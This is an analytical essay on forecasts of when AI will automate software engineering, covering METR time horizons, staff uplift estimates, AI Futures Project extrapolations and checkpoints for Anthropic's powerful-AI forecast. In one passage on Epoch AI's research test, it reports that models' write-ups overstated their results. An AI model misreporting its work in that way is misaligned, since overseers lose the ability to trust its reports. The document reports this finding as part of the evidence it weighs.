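Few employers would hire a programmer whose work failed half the time without warning. The judges of Marcus's bet with Brundage might even take "reliably" to mean that 99 out of 100 programs must work.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The curve for GPT-5 allows a rough estimate. It reaches 99% success only for tasks of about half a minute, and the 50% horizon was some 280 times as long. Applying the same ratio to a 50% horizon of 490 hours at the end of 2027 gives a 99% horizon of about an hour and three quarters.

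METR has responded to this kind of objection by saying that it expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but later. With GPT-5's curve and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about two and a half years after. Two and a half years is a long delay for a forecast with a 2027 deadline. But 99% is a harsh standard for long tasks, because METR's own contractors often failed, and companies have long relied on tests and reviews to catch good engineers' mistakes.

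Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of the objection. He estimates METR's horizon from an index of many benchmarks and compares it with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, his estimates are 33 times as long as the same models' horizon on OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as on Google's. His estimate for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

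Some of that gap comes from the comparison he chose. The 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement, and it is several times the 3 to 7 hours estimated above from METR's ratios. The 80% line is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If one request in five is impossible because a file is missing or the idea behind it is wrong, even a perfect AI can't complete more than 80% of requests, and its 80% horizon is close to zero.

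The comparison at 50% avoids most of these problems and still shows a large gap. Without help, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work is probably two or three hours. METR's figure is a working week, more than ten times as long. In spring, Greenblatt thought AI's horizon was only two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, and that the gap was not growing quickly. Either the gap has grown since, or OpenAI's research tasks are harder than average.

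Naam also finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is his most important claim, because a widening gap between the two would undermine the forecast, while a constant gap would only delay it. Four months is a short period, though, and staff tend to give better models harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

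### Tasks that AI can check for itself

AI does far better than METR's horizon suggests on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks, assuming the AI may spend about as much as a person would cost. He put the horizon at around 20 times METR's and thought that more than 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of four.

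The high figure depends heavily on the low success rate. At a 90% success rate, Greenblatt expected the horizon on such tasks to be hours or days even at the end of 2026. An AI that succeeds half the time at projects that take several years may still fail one time in ten at jobs that take a day.

When results are easy to check, the AI can correct its own mistakes as it works, and a company can automatically reward it for correct results in training. Greenblatt suspects that correcting mistakes during the work matters more. Tasks that a company can score in training but that the AI can't check for itself seem much closer to hard-to-check tasks than to easy-to-check ones. METR's tasks are scored automatically, but the AI can't always test its work well along the way, which may explain why its horizon on them is so much shorter.

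Some software is hard to build by trial and error even when the final result is easy to check. Greenblatt mentions programs that run on many machines at once and programs that depend on clever algorithms. A bad early choice about the structure of such a program can spoil all the later work, and fixing failed tests one by one doesn't repair it.

How much closer this brings the Automated Coder depends on how much of an AI company's coding is of the easy kind. Greenblatt includes building well-specified internal tools and writing fast versions of exactly described experiments. He excludes much of the work on large training runs, because checking a change can require an expensive experiment. When he had AI try to improve something that experts had already optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was bad at choosing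 which ideas to pursue.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included tasks of the opposite kind. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about rapid automation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

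Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

None of these results includes a time horizon, and it would be hard to calculate one. If no model's test design is any good, there is no task length at which success crosses 50%. A task's length may also have little to do with its difficulty. For example, an AI may fail to see in a week that an experiment is pointless, when an experienced researcher can see it in five minutes.

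That makes it difficult to forecast when judgement will catch up. Greenblatt guesses that judgement depends mostly on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He also guesses that pretraining improves perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If we apply this literally to a doubling time of 3.6 months, judgement would double every 7 to 11 months. By the end of 2027 it would improve by a factor of two to four, while the horizon on METR's other tasks would rise by a factor of 12. He thought pretraining might speed up in 2026, which would narrow the difference.

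An Automated Coder could do without some of this judgement, because the company keeps its researchers. But the company loses the engineers who decide how to structure a large program and notice when a request makes no sense. Greenblatt found that poor taste in software was often the main obstacle on less well-specified tasks, and a major cause of bad code even when the instructions were perfectly clear.

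## What do speed-ups inside AI companies imply?

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast the Automated Coder from uplift, because they are much less uncertain about the uplift it would give than about its time horizon. But today's uplift is hard to measure. Estimates for Anthropic's staff in 2026 range from about 1.5x to 12x.

### What "4x" can mean

Some of that spread comes from different meanings of "productive". In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt separates several things a company might mean by saying that AI makes its staff four times as productive. It might mean that AI is as valuable as having every employee do everything four times as fast without it, including meetings and thinking, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration. It might mean that AI is as valuable as having four times as many employees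 without it, which is worth much less because some work has to happen in order and people in large teams slow each other down. It might also mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, or that AI did three quarters of the work.

The claim about last week's work is the easiest to overstate. Suppose an engineer has AI build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken her 16 hours by hand. She was 16 times as fast on that task. But the dashboard saves her only half an hour, so she would never have built it by hand, and she has lost half an hour overall. To account for this, METR (2026) asked separately in its own survey how much AI had increased people's speed and how much it had increased the value of what they produced.

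### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure a speed-up is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long the tasks took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

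The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to 2026. But the gap between the speed-up participants felt and the slowdown METR measured is still a good reason to be careful with self-reports.

A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that the ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took only 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

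METR considers these figures very weak evidence, because many of the most enthusiastic AI users no longer wanted to take part. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

If developers keep even a few tasks out of a trial, the trial can miss most of the speed-up from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take her four hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 38, so she is about 1.5 times as fast. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, METR will find no speed-up. METR thinks this kind of selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, and that its estimate of the speed-up is probably a lower bound.

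Some participants also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to record how long each task took. Most engineers at AI companies probably work this way now, which makes it harder to repeat a trial there that times tasks one by one.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic asks its employees how much AI speeds up their work. Their answers rose from about 1.25x to 4x in seven months, according to the AI Futures Project, which takes the 4x from an April 2026 survey. In between, in November 2025, heavy users at the company reported a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, according to figures relayed in a forum post by wunan. A few high answers can easily produce a gap that large. If five people answer 1.5x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 8x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.2x. Comparing surveys that used different averages, or asked different groups, could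 therefore show a rise even if nobody had become faster.

METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company had used in its February risk report, for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that matters more in a small sample.

By October 2026 the figure had risen further, to about 12x. This was the average speed-up that staff attributed to the best internal model in informal emoji polls on the company's Slack. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

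Greenblatt did not believe the 4x figure if it meant serial labour acceleration. In April he guessed, with low confidence, that the speed-up was about 1.55x for all work at Anthropic and 1.75x for engineering alone. Slightly earlier, in *My picture of the present in AI*, he had put the engineering speed-up at 1.4x at the start of the year and about 1.6x by spring. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. Anthropic had not published the survey question or how long people spent answering it.

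Greenblatt also found the 4x hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall rate of progress would take an uplift about ten times what it had observed, or around 40x. He thinks that about 5x would be enough. If Anthropic meant its estimate literally, it must think that its researchers' speed has remarkably little effect on progress. More likely, the survey measured something vaguer than labour.

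If Greenblatt came to believe the 4x figure, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away, in the summer of 2027.

### Working back from the code

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, tried to avoid self-reports altogether. Anthropic had said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. A standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas production function, turns this into an uplift for the researcher's whole job:

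U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. If they spent 30%, like the engineer in the earlier example of Amdahl's law, U is about 1.9x.

Amdahl's law capped that engineer at 1.43 times her old speed because it assumed that the rest of her work stayed the same. In Kwa's model, extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. For example, a researcher can run ten rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. He argues that this happens because, if code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double both kinds of work, and would have no reason to write eight times as much code.

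The argument assumes that Anthropic's developers write only code that is worth their time. Kwa admits that they may write some code because doing so has become fun, and that AI's code may be wordier. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold, and a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with important code gives an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x. His central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5x.

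The same formula gives 6.7x for the 45-fold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reported for the third quarter. But output is unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in one quarter. Either the two figures count different things or much of the new code is worth very little, and in both cases the formula's answer is too high.

| Method | Whose work | When | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, returning developers | Open-source tasks | From August 2025 | 1.2x (0.9x to 1.6x) |
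| METR's second trial, new recruits | Open-source tasks | From August 2025 | 1.04x (0.9x to 1.2x) |
| Greenblatt's guess | All technical work at Anthropic | April 2026 | 1.55x |
| Kwa's model | Anthropic researchers | Second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5x |
| Anthropic's survey | Anthropic staff | April 2026 | 4x |
| Slack polls | Anthropic staff | October 2026 | About 12x |

The models improved during these months, so the figures should rise over time. But Greenblatt's guess and the survey are from the same month and differ by a factor of more than 2.5.

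### Why research speeds up by less than coding

Even if AI sped up all of a researcher's work, not just coding, research would speed up by less because testing ideas also requires computing power. A team that prepares experiments four times as fast will soon have experiments waiting for chips. Some of AI's improvement also comes from training models on more computing power, and that part would continue at the same pace even if researchers worked no faster.

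Greenblatt puts rough numbers on both effects. He models the speed of algorithmic progress (better ways to train and run AI) as L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is serial labour acceleration and C is the increase in computing power for experiments. He assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest. With C held at 1, his formula gives these results.

| Labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
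|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |
| 20x | 5.2x | 3.8x |

He is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Doubling the overall rate of progress would take an uplift of 3.7x at an exponent of 0.7 and about 21x at 0.3. Two people who agree that a company is progressing twice as fast can therefore disagree by a factor of almost six about how much faster its staff are working.

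### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple forecast based on uplift. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The subtraction is needed because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all, so only the part above 1 measures AI's contribution. If u is today's uplift and U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, the time left is:

doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

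Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were 2x for u, 20x for U and five months for the doubling time. Growing from u − 1 to U − 1 is then a 19-fold increase, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028, almost five months after the deadline.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Doubling time | Months left | Arrival |
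|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 4x | 20x | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.5x | 20x | 5 months | 26 | October 2028 |

The forecast depends less on U than on the other two inputs, the doubling time and the uplift in August. Raising U from 20x to the 32x in the group's full model adds less than one doubling. Kokotajlo's values put the forecast date only slightly after the end of 2027. If everything else stays the same, a doubling time under 3.9 months or an August uplift above 2.9x would bring the date before the end of 2027.

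The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x, was well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They treated it as if it had arrived later, when the trend would have reached its level. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that uplift was growing more slowly. Going from 3.5 to five months moves the forecast date from before the end of 2027 to after it.

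The 3.5-month doubling time also depends heavily on the smallest number in the calculation, the 1.25x uplift that staff reported in the first survey. If they had answered 1.5x, uplift minus 1 would have risen only sixfold, and the same correction would give a doubling time of about 4.8 months, moving the forecast from November 2027 to May 2028. Hardly anyone can tell whether AI makes them 25% or 50% faster, and the developers in METR's first trial could not tell whether it made them faster at all.

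Lifland and colleagues reply that a steady bias would not affect the growth rate. If staff always overstate uplift minus 1 by a factor of three, the estimated doubling time is still correct. But the bias may have grown, because as agents wrote more of the code, staff probably produced more work like the dashboard, which feels very fast to produce but adds little value.

Defining u wrongly can cause as large an error as measuring it badly. The formula needs the uplift on coding alone, which is higher than the uplift on a researcher's whole job. In Kwa's simplest model, making coding eight times as fast makes the whole job 2.8 times as fast. With a u of 8, the formula gives March 2027. With the 12x from October's Slack polls, it gives February 2027, which shows that those polls are weak evidence.

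Growth may also not stay exponential. In the full AI Futures Model, the doublings speed up as AI nears full automation of coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, raised the opposite possibility, that uplift will grow more slowly because AI's judgement and honesty will improve more slowly than its technical skill. In August, the three forecasters' overall median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

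The group's third method uses revenue. The group relates the leading AI company's revenue to the capability of its models, extends the trend, and guesses how much such a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue is easier to check than uplift, but the revenue threshold for an Automated Coder is a guess. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a threefold error in that threshold moves the forecast date by about seven months.

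Kokotajlo got similar dates from the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is only weak support because he chose the thresholds for all three methods himself. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing thresholds, but may still have been biased towards its existing views.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and tried to work out why, rather than measuring uplift directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased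 models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. It left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, where the evidence is strongest.

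The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

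When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Anthropic's older models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The unreleased models pushed the estimate up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic document gave about 1.7x. He writes that the newer internal models make it hard to maintain that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, though you could argue this from the public models alone.

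AI companies can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October, AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

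That guess gives a rough estimate of uplift. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula then implies a labour uplift of about 4x. The ends of METR's range, 1.3x and 3x, imply about 1.7x and 9x. With these uplifts, an Automated Coder at 20x and a doubling time of five months, the extrapolation from October gives November 2027 for the central figure and April 2027 to autumn 2028 for the range. The dates should be somewhat earlier, since uplift is higher on coding than on all research, but the range would probably still include the deadline.

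Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, reached a higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasons that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour uplift must be the square of that, or 4x to 9x. She adds that researchers who find the easy improvements faster also run out of them faster, so uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Greenblatt's formula leaves this out. She thinks uplift may need to be around 10x after several months of rapid progress.

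Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the 12x in the Slack polls. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both her estimate and a poll answered by emoji could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Her argument still makes the lowest estimates harder to defend. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. His guess of 1.55x for labour in April corresponds to about 1.2x in his own formula, well below METR's central estimate for October.

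Even a 10x uplift would not mean that AI companies could do without their engineers. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

### Work that companies hand to AI

Company figures on delegated work show more concretely how much people still do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

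If those tasks were all the work, the agents' share took no time, and people did the other 54% no faster than before, the work would go 1.85 times as fast. AI help with that 54% would raise the figure, and time spent finding wrong results would lower it. Staff also chose these tasks to delegate, so the agents would probably do worse on other work.

Anthropic estimates, using its own models to rate the work, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The same arithmetic gives a speed-up of only 1.35x for that share, although "leading" work under human supervision is a stricter standard than helping with it. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that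 Claude will take over the remaining work as quickly as it took over the first tasks, which were presumably the easiest to hand over.

Epoch AI tested one of the harder parts of AI research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

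This is good evidence that full automation of AI research is some way off, at least for the models Epoch AI tested. It is much weaker evidence about the Automated Coder. A model could speed up coding a lot without being able to invent a training method, and a company with an Automated Coder would still have researchers to invent new methods.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can track the benchmark scores of released models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) did so and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures. But Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A faster trend in public scores therefore can't show that AI is speeding up researchers at AI companies.

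To evaluate these forecasts, outsiders need the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but readers can't examine the analysis behind that finding or see why METR settled on 80% for AI's share.

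METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and kept control of its own methods and conclusions. But it disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disclosed that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

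The estimate could still be right despite the redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the details would show other companies how to go faster. Brinsa describes a case where a document's public version was more reassuring than its private one. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A reader of the public version could reasonably have assumed something like 1.5.

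Companies could release some of the most useful evidence without helping their competitors. Greenblatt asks Anthropic to publish its exact survey questions and to say how seriously it takes the answers, and would prefer an outside organisation to run the surveys. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. If a company asked the same staff the same question every three months during 2027, outsiders would have a much better estimate of the doubling time, even if every answer was too high.

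## Which earlier results show whether a forecast is on course?

If AI is going to automate software work by the end of 2027, some observable results should come first. A checkpoint is one of these earlier results, and it is more likely if the forecast is on course than if it is not. A reader can find one by starting with the claimed event and working out what would probably have to be true a few months earlier, then a few months before that. For example, an AI that will do all of a company's engineering in December should probably be finishing most week-long tasks without help by the summer.

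A checkpoint is only useful if believers in the forecast expect it and sceptics doubt it. In his November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt wanted predictions that Anthropic expected to come true, that he did not, and that would change his mind if they did. He expected AI company revenue of around $100 billion a year by May 2027 even though he thought Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" very unlikely to come true, so reaching that figure would do little to settle the disagreement. A result that even believers doubt is no more useful, because its absence wouldn't count against their forecast.

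Working backward also assumes that progress is fairly smooth. Someone who expects a breakthrough in November 2027 can't offer any checkpoints before then. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, messier path make similar predictions until AI is already very strong. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there would be plenty of evidence before then, but that people would have to interpret it carefully. He worried that they wouldn't change their minds without obvious, conclusive evidence.

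### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic published very few checkpoints for its forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. The only one Greenblatt knew of was Dario Amodei's prediction about the share of code written by AI. So Greenblatt wrote a definition and a timeline himself.

He defined powerful AI as AI that can do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people would. It would also have to be able to do virtually all the remote research work at any one company in most scientific fields, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do from home. He allowed for a shortage of computing power, so the AI would not have to take over all these jobs at once.

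Greenblatt read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, but was willing to extend it to the first six. If AI obviously can't do any of these kinds of work at the start of July 2027, the forecast has clearly failed. This test is lenient, because the forecast would not clearly fail if AI had automated AI research but couldn't do an accountant's job.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far above the trend. METR's trend at the time implied that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time at three-hour tasks. Automating engineering would also require AI to beat the best engineers at their hardest tasks, while METR compares it with merely good engineers. Even after AI automated engineering, Greenblatt thought powerful AI might take another one to four years.

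He considered several objections. One was that AI might speed up its own development, but he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would make AI progress only about 70% faster. Another was that a breakthrough might beat the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large came about once a decade. He had more sympathy for the argument that AI had barely been able to work as a software agent 18 months earlier, so another 18 months of progress at that rate might be enough. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

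### Greenblatt's timeline

Greenblatt built his timeline by compressing *AI 2027*, because he thought Anthropic's date required the same kind of acceleration. He estimated that the scenario reaches powerful AI in September 2027. In October 2025 he judged that real AI was at the scenario's level for June 2025, about four months behind. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that level to powerful AI, but Anthropic's forecast left only 17, from October 2025 to March 2027, so every stage had to take about 60% as long. The six months between a Superhuman Coder and powerful AI became about three and a half.

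He then filled in the earlier steps, assuming that progress would speed up. His task lengths refer to randomly chosen engineering tasks inside an AI company. He estimated AI's time horizon on these tasks by halving METR's figure.

| Due | Step in the timeline | What is known in early December 2026 | Can the public judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers are 1.8x as fast | Roughly met. Greenblatt's own estimates for spring were 1.6x and 1.75x | No, the estimates rest partly on private information |
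| March 2026 | AI completes most day-long tasks | Nearly met. Half of Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 6 hours | Partly, from METR's figures |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3x as fast | Unclear. Estimates for spring run from 1.75x to 4x | No |
| June 2026 | AI completes most two-week tasks | Missed. Half of the 40-hour horizon reported in November is 20 hours | Partly, from METR's figures |
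| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5x as fast | Plausible. METR's central estimate for October implies about 4x for all research labour, and probably more for engineering | No, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| September 2026 | AI completes most tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks | Missed by a wide margin. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October | Yes, if OpenAI's figures are accurate |
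| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting the compiler for the language Rust | Partly met, and early. Claude had written a C compiler almost alone by spring | Yes, outsiders can run such tests |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Almost certainly missed. In October AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training | Partly, from METR's and the companies' reports |

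The timeline continues with the automation of AI research in February 2027 and powerful AI in March.

Progress on task length is about seven months behind the timeline. November's internal horizon of 20 hours matches the timeline's April, between the 8 hours predicted for March and the 80 hours predicted for June. If the 20-hour figure is wrong by a factor of two, the matching date could be anywhere from March to May. Greenblatt had predicted that December 2026 would look like the timeline's March, so on this measure he was close but slightly too pessimistic.

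The speed-up of engineers, by contrast, seems to have come sooner than Greenblatt expected. He forecast 1.75x by the end of 2026, and by April he thought Anthropic's engineers were already there. If METR's central estimate is right, the speed-up in October was near the 5x that the timeline has for September. Greenblatt had given the timeline larger speed-ups at each level of ability than he expected, to match what he took to be Anthropic's view. Even those seem to have been too small for the length of task that AI could do.

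Both results could be right. An engineer who supervises ten agents and corrects each one twice a day may get a lot done, even though none of the agents could finish a two-week task alone. But the speed-up estimate is much weaker than the other result, because it comes from a formula and a range that goes as low as about 1.7x.

Other forecasters who extrapolated task length were also too cautious. Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon on METR's tasks would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The November figure is about 40 hours, near the fast end of her forecast.

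Progress is clearly behind this timeline for Anthropic's forecast, but the company never endorsed the timeline. It is also Greenblatt's estimate of the middle of Anthropic's range, so someone who gave the forecast a 50% chance would expect slower progress than this about half the time. Greenblatt wrote in advance that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline, as it was in 2026, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before and Anthropic should probably expect it later.

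Even if the June results had been a complete success, with engineers three times as fast and AI usually finishing multi-week tasks, Greenblatt would have raised his estimate only from 6% to perhaps 15%, so much of his doubt must have concerned the later steps.

The threshold Anthropic has since adopted for the pace of AI progress is a poor checkpoint, because the company can reach it just by becoming more optimistic. Under its safety policy of July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects AI to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Including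 expectations is sensible in a safety rule, which ought to take effect early.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it contains many dated numbers. Its method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, measure how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, and then adjust the remaining dates. This relative speed is called a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 0.5x means events are moving half as fast as the scenario.

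For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The increase took about six months, compared with two to three in the scenario, and the group scored this at 44%.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put overall progress at roughly 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The worst miss among the benchmarks was on SWE-bench Verified, in which AI fixes real problems in open-source programs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 also overestimated the score, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%.

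OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run. Most of the predictions without numbers also held up, although the leading American companies were within about two months of each other, while the leader in the scenario was three to nine months ahead.

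Uplift scored only 17%, but this is measured from the group's original estimate for early 2025. After METR's first trial, the group decided that estimate was too high. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.30x to 1.60x, and the group now believes it rose from 1.05x to 1.35x. The increase is the same, but measured from the old starting point, uplift has gained only 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, or 17%. Daniel Kokotajlo commented under the Second Thoughts article that uplift had grown at about the expected rate from a lower base. The lower base still matters because the scenario's later events depend on how high uplift gets.

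In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on which metrics it used and how it averaged them, and used 75% to work out dates. By then revenue was further ahead, and valuations had roughly caught up with the $1 trillion projected in the scenario for April 2026. The scenario also predicted that China would bring its AI projects together under the state in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign that this had happened.

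### From a pace to a date

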